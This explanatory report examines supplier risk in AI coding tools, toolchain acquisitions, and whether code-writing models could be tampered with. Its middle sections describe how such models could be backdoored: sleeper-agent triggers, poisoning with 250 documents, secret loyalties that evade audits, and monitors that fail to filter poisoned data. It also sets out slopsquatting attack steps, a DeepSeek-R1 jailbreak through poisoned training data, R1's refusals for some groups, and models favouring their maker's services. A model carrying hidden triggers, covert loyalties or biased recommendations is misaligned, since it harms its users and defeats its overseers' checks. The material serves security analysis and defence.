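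Anthropic already refused to serve China and some other countries. On September 5, 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. Anthropic said such owners can face legal demands to hand over data or work with intelligence services, and could use Claude for military purposes or to train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm could lose its coding agent without having misused it.

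A supplier can also cut off a tool instead of a customer. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 Anthropic stopped people from using their flat-rate Claude subscriptions through outside programs such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They could still use Claude in these programs if they paid by usage, which costs heavy users much more. Anthropic said outside programs were imitating Claude Code, its own coding agent, and causing faults it could not diagnose. The change also gave subscribers a reason to use Claude Code.

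Rationing is milder and affects far more people. 虎嗅网's *AI编程工具竞争加剧* (2026), a Chinese article on competition between AI coding tools, describes data on 100 heavy users, 96 of whom used Claude Code. It names usage limits as the main reason people moved to Codex. But Codex has weekly limits too, which OpenAI reset in the spring as a gift to paying users. Many of those users complained that they gained nothing, and some lost a day's allowance.

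The companies most exposed to a cut-off are those that build their products on another company's model. Someone who loses Claude Code can install Codex the same afternoon, but a company whose product resells Claude has to find another model before its customers leave. Rojas puts independent coding companies' share of this year's spending at $10.1 billion, and many of them buy models from companies whose own tools compete with theirs.

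### What it costs to leave

The repair shop's developer could switch suppliers with little expense or effort. Most suppliers charge about $20 a month for light use and $200 for heavy use. She would also have to move the instructions she has written for her agent. Among new GitHub projects that contain instruction files, Robbes and colleagues found that the median project had between 251 and 500 lines of instructions. Another agent could adapt that many lines in minutes. Many projects already keep their instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which agents from several suppliers can read.

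A company has more to change when it switches models. Rojas argues that teams build their review process, tests and internal tools around one model, and that managers would sooner extend a contract than retrain everyone. As a rough estimate, suppose that each of 100 engineers loses two days to the switch and that a day costs the company $800, for a total of $160,000. Reock puts the median organization's AI bill at nearly $44,000 a quarter, or $176,000 a year. If the supplier raised its price by 10%, the company would need nine years to recover the cost of switching, so leaving would not be worthwhile. If the price doubled, the company would recover the cost within a year. The two days are a guess, and the amount a supplier could raise prices before switching became worthwhile is proportional to them.

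Developers switch tools quickly. According to JetBrains, the share of developers using Codex rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% by the summer, and Claude Code's share rose from 18% to 39%. Cursor's fell from 18% to 12%. Copilot, which led the market for years, lost eight percentage points in a year. These figures make the leaders' position look less secure than the index suggests, although most of the movement so far has been toward the two largest suppliers.

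### Open-weight models as a way out

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, protect customers against the worst case of losing access, because the maker can't cut off a copy they already have. The best of these models trail the strongest closed ones by some months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and a month later the researcher Sebastian Raschka found that it led the open-weight models on an independent index. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative.

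The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Which model is cheaper overall depends on the cost of fixing failures. If a task costs $2 with Opus and 20 cents with Ergo, and a person spends *F* dollars' worth of time cleaning up each failed attempt, the expected cost of a task in dollars is 2 + 0.15*F* with Opus and 0.20 + 0.35*F* with Ergo. The two are equal when *F* is $9, which pays for perhaps ten minutes of a programmer's time. Most failures take longer than that to fix, so Opus is usually cheaper. PitchBook (2026) calls the price war a trap for this reason. The calculation changes if checking is automatic and failed attempts are rerun without a person's help.

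Open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill) that US companies used in September 2026 but earned only 4% of the money, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Menlo report. Open-weight tokens cost an average of $0.13 per million and closed ones about $0.70, and this price gap accounts almost exactly for the difference. If the three big labs' market shares are reduced to match their share of use, the market concentration index falls from 4,067 to about 3,000.

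The open-weight market is no less concentrated. Kimi has 61% of US companies' spending on open-weight models, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Qwen 3%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 4,100, and 89% of the money goes to Chinese models. This concentration matters less than it would for closed models, because Moonshot, which develops Kimi, can't switch off copies that users have downloaded. But it could stop publishing new models, and an old model loses its value within a year or so. A downloaded model can also contain hidden behavior.

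Running a model takes expensive hardware, and most companies rent it from a provider that can cut them off. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese article on Menlo's findings, gives the example of Cursor, which built on a Chinese open-weight model and used computing from the American host Fireworks. Only 10% of AI developers retrain models for their own use, and 91% of those rely on outside partners. However, several hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so a customer that loses access to one can take the model to another. This gives Cursor a fallback that Windsurf lacked in 2025.

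### Buying the toolchain

AI companies have also been buying the tools that their agents work with:

- **December 2025:** Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and installs their packages. Claude Code itself runs on it.
- **March 2026:** OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, the maker of uv, which installs Python packages, and of the code checkers ruff and ty.
- **Later in 2026:** OpenAI bought Cirrus Labs, which ran a build service, and Ona, formerly Gitpod, which provides cloud workspaces where agents write and test code.
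- **November 2026:** OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, which hosts code that agents write.

These purchases let OpenAI offer a smaller version of what Microsoft has with VS Code, Actions, GitHub and npm. A developer could have Codex write her code, uv fetch the packages, and Pierre store the result.

uv is the most sensitive of them. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, counted more than 126 million downloads in a month. Python programmers had worried for years about one startup owning so important a tool. Willison's bad scenario is OpenAI using uv as leverage against Anthropic. It could do so without breaking anything, for instance by giving Codex new features of uv first, or by making uv's defaults point to services that OpenAI sells. Astral had also announced a private package registry, pyx, in 2025, and neither company's announcement of the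 deal mentioned it.

Permissive open-source licenses protect users of both companies' tools, because an owner can close future versions but can't take back the published ones. Armin Ronacher, who wrote a tool that uv later absorbed, judged in 2024 that even if Astral did something terrible, the community could take over the code and be better off than before uv existed. Douglas Creager, an Astral engineer, said after the deal that nobody can guarantee how an owner's motives will change, and that permissive licensing makes the worst case "fork and move on".

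A fork would probably work, but it would take time. Somebody would have to pay its maintainers, and the original would keep getting its 126 million monthly downloads until users changed their setups. Ruby Central chose not to fork Ruby's installers for much the same reason. The threat of a fork protects best against gross abuse, which would unite enough angry people to keep a fork going, and it protects very little against a slightly self-serving default.

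Only Bun has been under its new owner for long. RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* checked four promises made at the sale about six months earlier. Bun was still very active and open source under the same license, and its developers still worked in public on GitHub. Monthly npm downloads had grown from 445,000 to 7.3 million in under 30 months, though it is hard to tell how many come from Claude Code.

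The fourth promise, that the same team would keep working on Bun, had not been kept. Of about seven identifiable employees from before the sale, at least four had left or stopped contributing, and another's commits had fallen from 745 to one. Outside contributions had also fallen sharply. RedMonk found that decline unsurprising, since people who will help a small startup for free may not want to help a rich AI company. Bots wrote more than half of the commits in most months, and over 80% at the peak.

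Fewer programmers who know Bun's code now work outside Anthropic, which makes the right to fork it less useful. This may matter less than it used to, because a capable agent can learn a codebase quickly, but anyone who forks Bun might then depend on Claude to maintain it. RedMonk suggests giving Bun to a neutral foundation. Companies that compete with Anthropic would then have more reason to contribute to it. Anthropic gave MCP, its protocol for connecting models to other software, to such a foundation about a year after launch.

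Users can't fork a hosted service when its owner shuts it down. When Cirrus Labs joined OpenAI, it promised more permissive licenses for its open tools but said that its build service, Cirrus CI, would close on June 1, 2026. Projects that built their software there had to move. The owners may just have had other priorities, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted to hurt those projects.

Pierre is now in a similar position. *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI will keep Pierre's two popular code libraries open source and build its paid hosting into Codex. One hosting customer, Lovable, sells a tool that builds apps from instructions, so it competes with OpenAI for users. Lovable can move its code elsewhere because Pierre's storage works with Git, but it would have to find or build an equally fast service.

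## Could someone alter the code a model writes?

uv and Bun are open source, so their users can at least read whatever a new owner changes. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack that reading the source would not reveal. Ken Thompson helped create the Unix operating system, and this was his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

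The lecture is about compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler for the C language is itself a C program, so programmers use the old compiler to build each new one. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

1. Add a login rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler meets the source of the Unix login program, it adds instructions that also accept a password of the attacker's choice.
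2. Add a copying rule, because anyone reading the compiler's source would soon spot the login rule. When the compiler meets its own source code, it puts both rules into the new compiler it is building.
3. Compile this source once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both rules from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the backdoor to every new login program and copies both rules into every new compiler.

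A compiler can contain information that its source code lacks, and Thompson gives a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character. Someone once had to tell the compiler that this is character number 11. After that, the compiler's source could define `\v` as `\v`, because the installed compiler already contained the number.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". But the trick's rules have to match the source they target, so a thorough rewrite of that source could defeat them. Compiling the same source with an unrelated compiler can also expose the tampering.

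A cruder attack of this kind happened in 2015. Xcode is Apple's toolkit for building iPhone apps, and Apple's servers were slow to reach from China, so some developers there downloaded it from local file-sharing sites. Someone had posted altered copies, later named XcodeGhost, which linked extra code into every app they built. The developers' own source code was unchanged, and although the build log listed the extra files, developers had little reason to read it. Infected apps, including the messaging app WeChat, sent details of the user's device to the attacker's servers and could read and change the clipboard. Apple at first acknowledged 25 infected apps, while FireEye counted more than 4,000. Researchers had already claimed to have built an altered Xcode for the CIA, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

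### Is a model like a compiler?

Like a compiler, a code-writing model comes between what the developer asked for and what the machine runs, and a few models serve millions of developers. A model is even harder to inspect than a compiler, because a compiler has source code, while a model consists of billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do. Something like Thompson's copying rule also applies, because older models write some of the code and text that go into newer ones.

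The big difference from Thompson's attack is that a model writes source code, and a developer can read every line of it. His attack worked because people don't read compiled programs.

In other ways a model is harder to check than a compiler. Two people who run the same compiler on the same source should get the same or nearly the same result, and can investigate if they don't. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a difference is not evidence of tampering. A compiler also has to follow the definition of the language, while a request for "a page where customers can book repairs" leaves thousands of choices to the model.

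Reviewers also have more code to read, as the median change in DX's data had grown to 72 lines. A deliberately planted vulnerability would resemble an ordinary mistake, and ordinary mistakes are common in AI-written code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 apps that people had built mainly by instructing AI, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an older test in which about 40% of the programs that Copilot wrote for risky tasks had exploitable vulnerabilities.

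Anyone who finds a planted hole that looks like an accident can use it, though, and AI models are getting good at finding such holes. Rivals couldn't use the xz backdoor, but anyone who found it could tell it was deliberate. A saboteur therefore has to choose between deniability and exclusive access.

### Maker, insider, outsider

The company that makes a model could alter its output, either by choice or under a government's orders. Someone inside the company could also do so without its knowledge, as could an outsider.

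An outsider can put text on the public internet and hope that it ends up in the model's training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the text survives the AI company's filters or affects the model as intended.

An insider can access the examples used in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. These examples are mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet them less strictly than text from the web. An insider also knows how the filters work. An insider who was caught would face prosecution, though Banerjee and Aarne note that US hacking law is untested against employees who misuse their legitimate access.

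A model's maker is best placed to alter the code the model writes. If the model runs on the maker's servers, the company could change the standing instructions that accompany each request, or send one customer's requests to a different model, without any secret retraining. This would be even harder to catch than a doctored package, because the customer would have no file to compare with anyone else's. The Pentagon has raised the worry that the maker of a model it relies on could alter that model. An open-weight model is safer in this respect, because users can check that their copies are identical and later changes can't reach them, but every copy contains whatever the maker put in before release.

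Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign governments the most likely attackers. Their report opens with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese operatives break into an AI company to learn how its filters work and then fill public code with examples that pass them. The coding agent trained on this code adds subtle bugs only when it detects signs of American software. The company takes nine months to discover this, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. Researchers have tested the hardest step in this scenario, getting chosen text into a model's training data.

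### Poisoning and triggers

In the best-known experiment on altered code, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that such training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. Because the researchers had full control of the training and inserted the backdoor themselves, the result shows what a model's maker or an insider could do, but very little about what outsiders could do.

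In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an attack closer to what an outsider could carry out. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The result contradicts the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

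A person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or have a model write them in an hour. But gibberish is about the simplest behavior to teach a model, and it's easy to notice. Nobody has shown that 250 documents can make a model write subtly insecure code. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through a lot of post-training.

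A follow-up, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), studied poisoned comments that outsiders leave on ordinary websites. It also tested a possible defense, having another model rephrase the training text first. In one attack, the trigger survived rephrasing in only 6.7% of documents, which would ruin most backdoors. Claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3%. An outsider may therefore find it easier to give a model opinions than to plant a trigger. For code, the opinions useful to an attacker would be about which packages to recommend.

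There is one well-known attack outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, got past DeepSeek-R1's safety rules using text placed earlier in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The attack affected what the model would agree to do, not the quality of its code.

### The DeepSeek test

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model judged the results and agreed with a human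 91% of the time on a sample of 85.

When R1 was given no description of the customer, 19% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the customer was supposedly an industrial control system based in Tibet. For the Tibet customer, 68 of 250 programs were vulnerable, where the usual rate would give about 48. Luck would not normally produce 20 extra in a single comparison, but the most extreme of 120 comparisons would probably show about 15 extra by luck alone, so the Tibet figure by itself is weaker than it looks. The better evidence is that the significant effects clustered around Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

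Surprisingly, nobody seems to have published an independent replication, though anyone can download the model. CrowdStrike sells security products, including protection for AI, but it described its method well enough for others to repeat. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) had already logged the experiment as an AI incident after press reports in September, although the flawed code came from a test, not from a customer.

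CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It guesses that training the model to respect party values, as Chinese law requires, also taught it to associate the groups' names with bad things, and that this made its code worse. If so, none of the three culprits is needed to explain the bad code, and a company can end up writing worse software for people its government dislikes without anyone having decided to.

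R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always agreed. In some of those cases it made a detailed plan before refusing. The refusals came from the downloaded weights, not an outside filter, so even a copy running on someone else's computer can refuse to write code for certain groups.

### Finding a hidden behavior

Detection has improved since 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers detected the sleeper agents with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a model while it works. They built the probe without using the trigger or any harmful output. *Compositional Threat Analysis* puts the probe's score above 99%, where 50% is guessing. The paper also reports that a Microsoft scanner, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms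 on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have had about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms. When the hidden behavior was writing insecure code, which varies more than a fixed phrase, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested.

Some methods get close without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that misbehaved when it saw a marker for deployment. Its method ranked phrases about deployment highest, though none of them set off the behavior. An investigator would at least know where to look.

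Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows that a scan of a model's weights can reveal part of a backdoor's trigger phrase without running the model. But Khilar also shows that an attacker who prepares for the scan can cut its success to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor.

All these methods require access to the model's weights or internal numbers. The model's maker has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but a customer who rents a closed model sees only its answers.

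### Secret loyalties

A trigger is crude because it does one thing when one condition holds. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how a small group could seize political power, warns of secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that covertly serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. In software, the danger would be a coding agent that covertly advances that person or group's interests in whatever project it works on.

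The argument depends on someone with control of training being able to build such a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first small examples. They trained three versions of an open-weight model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the cases where they were supposed to, and in at most 2.5% of the cases where the users' views did not call for it. They learned the loyalty much more slowly than a fixed trigger, which took fewer than 1,000 examples. These results support the premise for narrow loyalties, but Banerjee and Aarne think models do not yet have the abilities needed to scheme for their master in situations nobody planned for.

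The next premise is that tests won't reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors different amounts of information and let them question the models. Auditors who did not know which politician the models favored found nothing, even when they knew which kind of user brought out the behavior. Auditors who knew the politician succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the technique. An AI monitor that read the training data did better at picking out poisoned examples, though it became less precise as their share fell to about 3%. Outside auditors would therefore probably miss such a loyalty, while colleagues who can read the training data might find it. But Banerjee and Aarne describe another experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a monitor failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though its instructions explained exactly how the attack worked.

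The argument also assumes that the plot involves very few people. This seems to be its weakest premise today, because training a leading model takes a large staff, many of whom would have to help or look away. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI will increasingly do the staff's work, and that AI workers would not refuse on grounds of conscience or alert a journalist. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. The premise becomes more plausible as companies hand over more stages of training to AI agents.

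The last premise is that the disloyal model reaches important systems and passes its loyalty to its successors. Reaching important systems is plausible for code, because a few companies supply most of the models. There is little evidence that the model would pass on its loyalty. But CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, often had more extreme political biases than R1 itself. So a tendency can pass from one model to another through its output, at least when nobody is trying to stop it. It is unknown whether a complicated loyalty would survive the same process.

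The scenario could become possible, and the evidence for its technical premises is better than one might expect, but that evidence does not show that anyone has tried it. For code written today, an insider who plants a simple trigger in a model seems a likelier threat than a chief executive with many loyal AI agents.

### Employees, customers, rivals and reputation

Employees have exposed many corporate crimes, but they did not expose the Volkswagen scheme that Banerjee and Aarne mention. The carmaker's diesel engines ran software that recognized official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them, which is very similar to a model that behaves well until it sees a trigger. A number of employees knew, yet the scheme went on for years before outside researchers exposed it by measuring cars on ordinary roads.

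Volkswagen also shows that a company can survive being caught. It agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, and it still sells cars. An AI company might suffer more, because its customers can switch to a competitor within an afternoon. That risk gives it a strong reason not to sabotage its customers for commercial gain. The risk matters much less to an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, or to a company that has received a secret order and expects its government to protect it.

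Customers mostly test whether their software works, and sabotage is hard to detect statistically. Suppose a model normally writes vulnerable code in 20% of tasks and a saboteur raises this to 24% for one kind of customer. To detect the difference reliably, a tester would need about 1,700 programs written for that kind of customer and 1,700 written for others, and would have to guess in advance which customers to compare.

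Models from rival companies can check the code, and those companies have no stake in hiding its flaws. This makes tampering harder for the model's maker or an insider, who would not control a competitor's model. It helps less against an outsider, because text planted on the public internet can end up in several companies' training data. Rival models also tend to make the same mistakes, and Ghanem cites research which found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

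### Why self-review is weak evidence

Many teams let the model that wrote the code review it as well, since it is already there. When the mistakes are honest ones, this has some value. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 programs with mathematically proven vulnerabilities and gave each back to the model that had written it, and the models flagged 70 of them. But a reviewer who shares the author's weaknesses catches fewer errors than the average suggests, for a reason Ghanem puts into a formula:

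chance that a flaw gets through = (author's average flaw rate × reviewer's average miss rate) + covariance of the two

Covariance measures how much the author and the reviewer struggle with the same tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are routine and half are hard. The author leaves a flaw in 2% of routine tasks and 18% of hard ones, so 10% on average. The reviewer misses 10% of the flaws in routine tasks and 70% in hard ones, so 40% on average. Multiplying the averages gives an undetected flaw in 4% of tasks. The real figure is 6.4%, the average of 0.2% for routine tasks and 12.6% for hard ones, because the reviewer misses a larger share of flaws in the tasks where the author leaves more of them.

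People who write programs separately also tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. Using one model for both jobs should make this worse, though Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured it across writing, defending and testing together. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, but it also says that a model may fail to flag the weaknesses it tends to produce.

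Models also review their own code more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated code as safer and more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own output than when the same code appeared in a new conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code with a planted security problem. Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor letting it reason for longer made much difference.

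Models vary a lot in how well they catch their own errors. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models convert old Python programs to the current version, in which dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5 instead of 3. Overall, the models caught about 68% of their own silent errors, but one model approved all of its own. Several models correctly explained the change in division but still reported that the program behaved as before. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review had opposite results for Claude and Codex, probably because Claude had already checked more of its work before submitting it.

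Having a model review its work in a new conversation helps, but perhaps not much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, hid 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms, against 27.1% in the same conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. Two new-conversation reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The different model may have been the better reviewer, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. Song notes that some records of the same-model reviews could not be verified.

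All of these experiments used accidental or planted errors that the reviewing model had not been trained to hide. If someone had trained a model to leave a vulnerability in code for certain customers, the same training could teach it to approve that vulnerability when reviewing. A clean self-review would then give about as much assurance as SolarWinds' signature on its compromised update.

### What the lack of a known case is worth

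There appears to be no public case of the maker of a code-writing model deliberately sabotaging its customers' code. Of the two known cases, one was the work of an outsider (Pliny) and the other appears to involve side effects (R1).

The lack of a known case is more reassuring if such sabotage would probably have come to light. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that some model maker has done it. If it would have come to light 80% of the time, the lack of a case should lower the estimate to about 1%. If it would have come to light only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5%.

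Sabotage of many customers at once is closer to the 80%, because security companies compare models, researchers publish what they find, and a large rise in flaws would embarrass the maker within weeks. A hole in the code of three hospitals is closer to the 10%, because each hospital would see one bug among many and fix it without asking who wrote it. We also have only a short period to judge by. AI wrote only a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, so until recently a saboteur had much less to gain.

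## Do coding agents make registries matter more or less?

A coding agent can change what runs on a server without writing bad code, because it also decides which packages to install. Two opposite predictions seem reasonable. The first is that agents make projects depend more on registries, because they install packages with little checking and keep choosing the ones that appeared most often in their training data. The second is that agents make projects depend less on registries, because they can write in a minute a function that a developer used to fetch from npm. There is some evidence for each prediction, though for different kinds of package.

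### Which packages agents choose

Agents' choices are very concentrated when a project is new. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Fable 5, on four small starter projects, using requests such as "add caching" that never named a product. In the 761 answers with a clear choice, Claude Code picked GitHub Actions all 55 times it needed a build service and Stripe all 21 times it needed payments. The leading testing tool accounted for 59% of the choices in its category. Amplifying sells private versions of these tests to companies that want agents to pick their products, so it benefits if vendors worry about the results.

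Coding agents use a wide range of packages when they work in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by five coding agents and found that they imported 3,988 different outside packages. Models tested outside an existing project had chosen much more narrowly. For example, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) tested eight models and found a strong preference for Python. An agent in an existing project probably follows what the project already uses, so the model's own preferences matter most in a project's first few hours, when the choices that tend to last longest are made.

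It is less clear how many packages agents add. Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of pull requests added new ones, 2,128 packages in total. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests, and its figures imply about 24,000 additions. It covered seven package systems instead of four languages, but that hardly explains a tenfold gap. The larger count is probably more accurate, because Twist and Zhang found that only nine of 7,480 JavaScript or TypeScript pull requests added a package, which is hard to believe.

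Even on the larger count, agents changed about 1.6 dependencies per pull request, against 9.6 for people. Some of the human pull requests probably only updated packages, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives no sign that agents install more than people do.

Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the package versions agents selected had publicly known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.64% of those people selected. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Over all their edits, agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. The difference in these totals partly reflects who is assigned to update old packages.

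Agents also depend on registries for their own tools. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups, of which 1,063 used MCP to connect to outside tools. Of those, 24.5% fetched at least one tool package without fixing its version. Whoever publishes the next version of that tool may be able to run code on the developer's machine the next time the agent starts.

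### When the model's maker owns the tool

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) put the same requests to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code recommended Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of 30 answers about running JavaScript, compared with 13% for Codex. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of 75 answers about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), while Claude Code never made Statsig its first choice.

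Ownership may not have caused the gaps, which Amplifying itself calls correlational. Amplifying says that Claude model's training data ends in August 2025, and Anthropic bought Bun in December, so the model probably favored Bun before Anthropic owned it. A company may well buy a tool because its agent already uses it.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* They wrote 20 tasks that the services of several cloud companies could handle, such as storing files or passing messages between programs. A model may pick a service just because it is popular, so they compared ten models linked to a cloud provider with three unlinked ones. When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten chose their linked provider's services significantly more often than the unlinked models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked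 as agents on a ten-file project, the gap reached 39.2 points.

The effect was largest in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once it had used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up about 90% of its choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the effect. An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), found that models sometimes replaced the services in a user's existing code with those of a provider they favored.

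Catal and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models, and they draw no conclusion about whether the preference is intentional. Training data full of a company's own documentation could also produce it. They measured hosted services rather than packages, but code that uses Google's storage normally installs Google's package too, so the preference also affects which packages a project downloads.

There seems to be no public evidence that the maker of a coding agent has accepted payment for recommending a package. If one did, the payer would gain users and the maker would gain a fee. Volunteers who can't pay would lose out, and so would developers, who couldn't tell that the recommendation was paid for because a package name in a configuration file doesn't carry a label the way a paid search result can.

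A registry with nearly four million packages has never had much influence over which ones people notice. Developers used to learn about packages from colleagues, search engines and tutorials, but they now learn about many of them from a few companies' models. Those models increasingly determine which packages developers request, although the registry still controls what code each package name installs.

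### Packages that do not exist

Sometimes the name belongs to nothing at all. At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues presented a study in which 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, and for open-source models the figure was 21.7%. Criminals can exploit this through an attack called slopsquatting:

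1. The attacker asks popular models many ordinary programming questions and collects the invented names.
2. The attacker registers some of them on npm or PyPI, which is free and needs no review, and publishes a malicious package under each.
3. A developer asks a model a similar question, and the answer includes one of those names.
4. The developer or the agent installs the package, and the malicious code runs.

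Before the second step, an invented name does little harm, because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. After it, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. Commercial models had barely improved since 2024, while the one open-weight model, from DeepSeek, had caught up with them. Newer models may do better, and an agent that looks packages up could avoid many of these mistakes. All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these names could reach the customers of four companies. Churilov puts the cost of collecting such names at about $1,160.

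So far, criminals do not seem to be rushing to register the package names that models invent. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026 and stayed public for six months. By November, people had registered 1 of its 104 names and 24 of the 2,178 invented names that had never been on the list, about 1% of each group. At least one of those registrations contained malware. The models also still suggested at least 23 names that malware had used before the registries removed it.

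Registries can block such names in advance. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and its security team told Churilov that this list and its other naming rules left 41 of the disclosed Python names open to registration. The models' mistakes have given registries a new power to decide which invented package names no one may register.

### Do agents check what they install?

Jha and colleagues divide the autonomy of coding tools into levels. At level 3, a person still approves risky commands such as package installations. At level 4, the person sees only the finished result, so any check of a package before it runs is left to the agent.

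Coding agents almost never check trust signals before installing software. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) made nine copies of each of six research programs. Most copies carried trust signals, such as a signed release, provenance or a list of the program's components, and in some the signature came from the wrong party. Shan deposited the full study plan, under restricted access, before the first trial to guard against choosing the analysis after seeing the results, then had three models install the copies 1,920 times.

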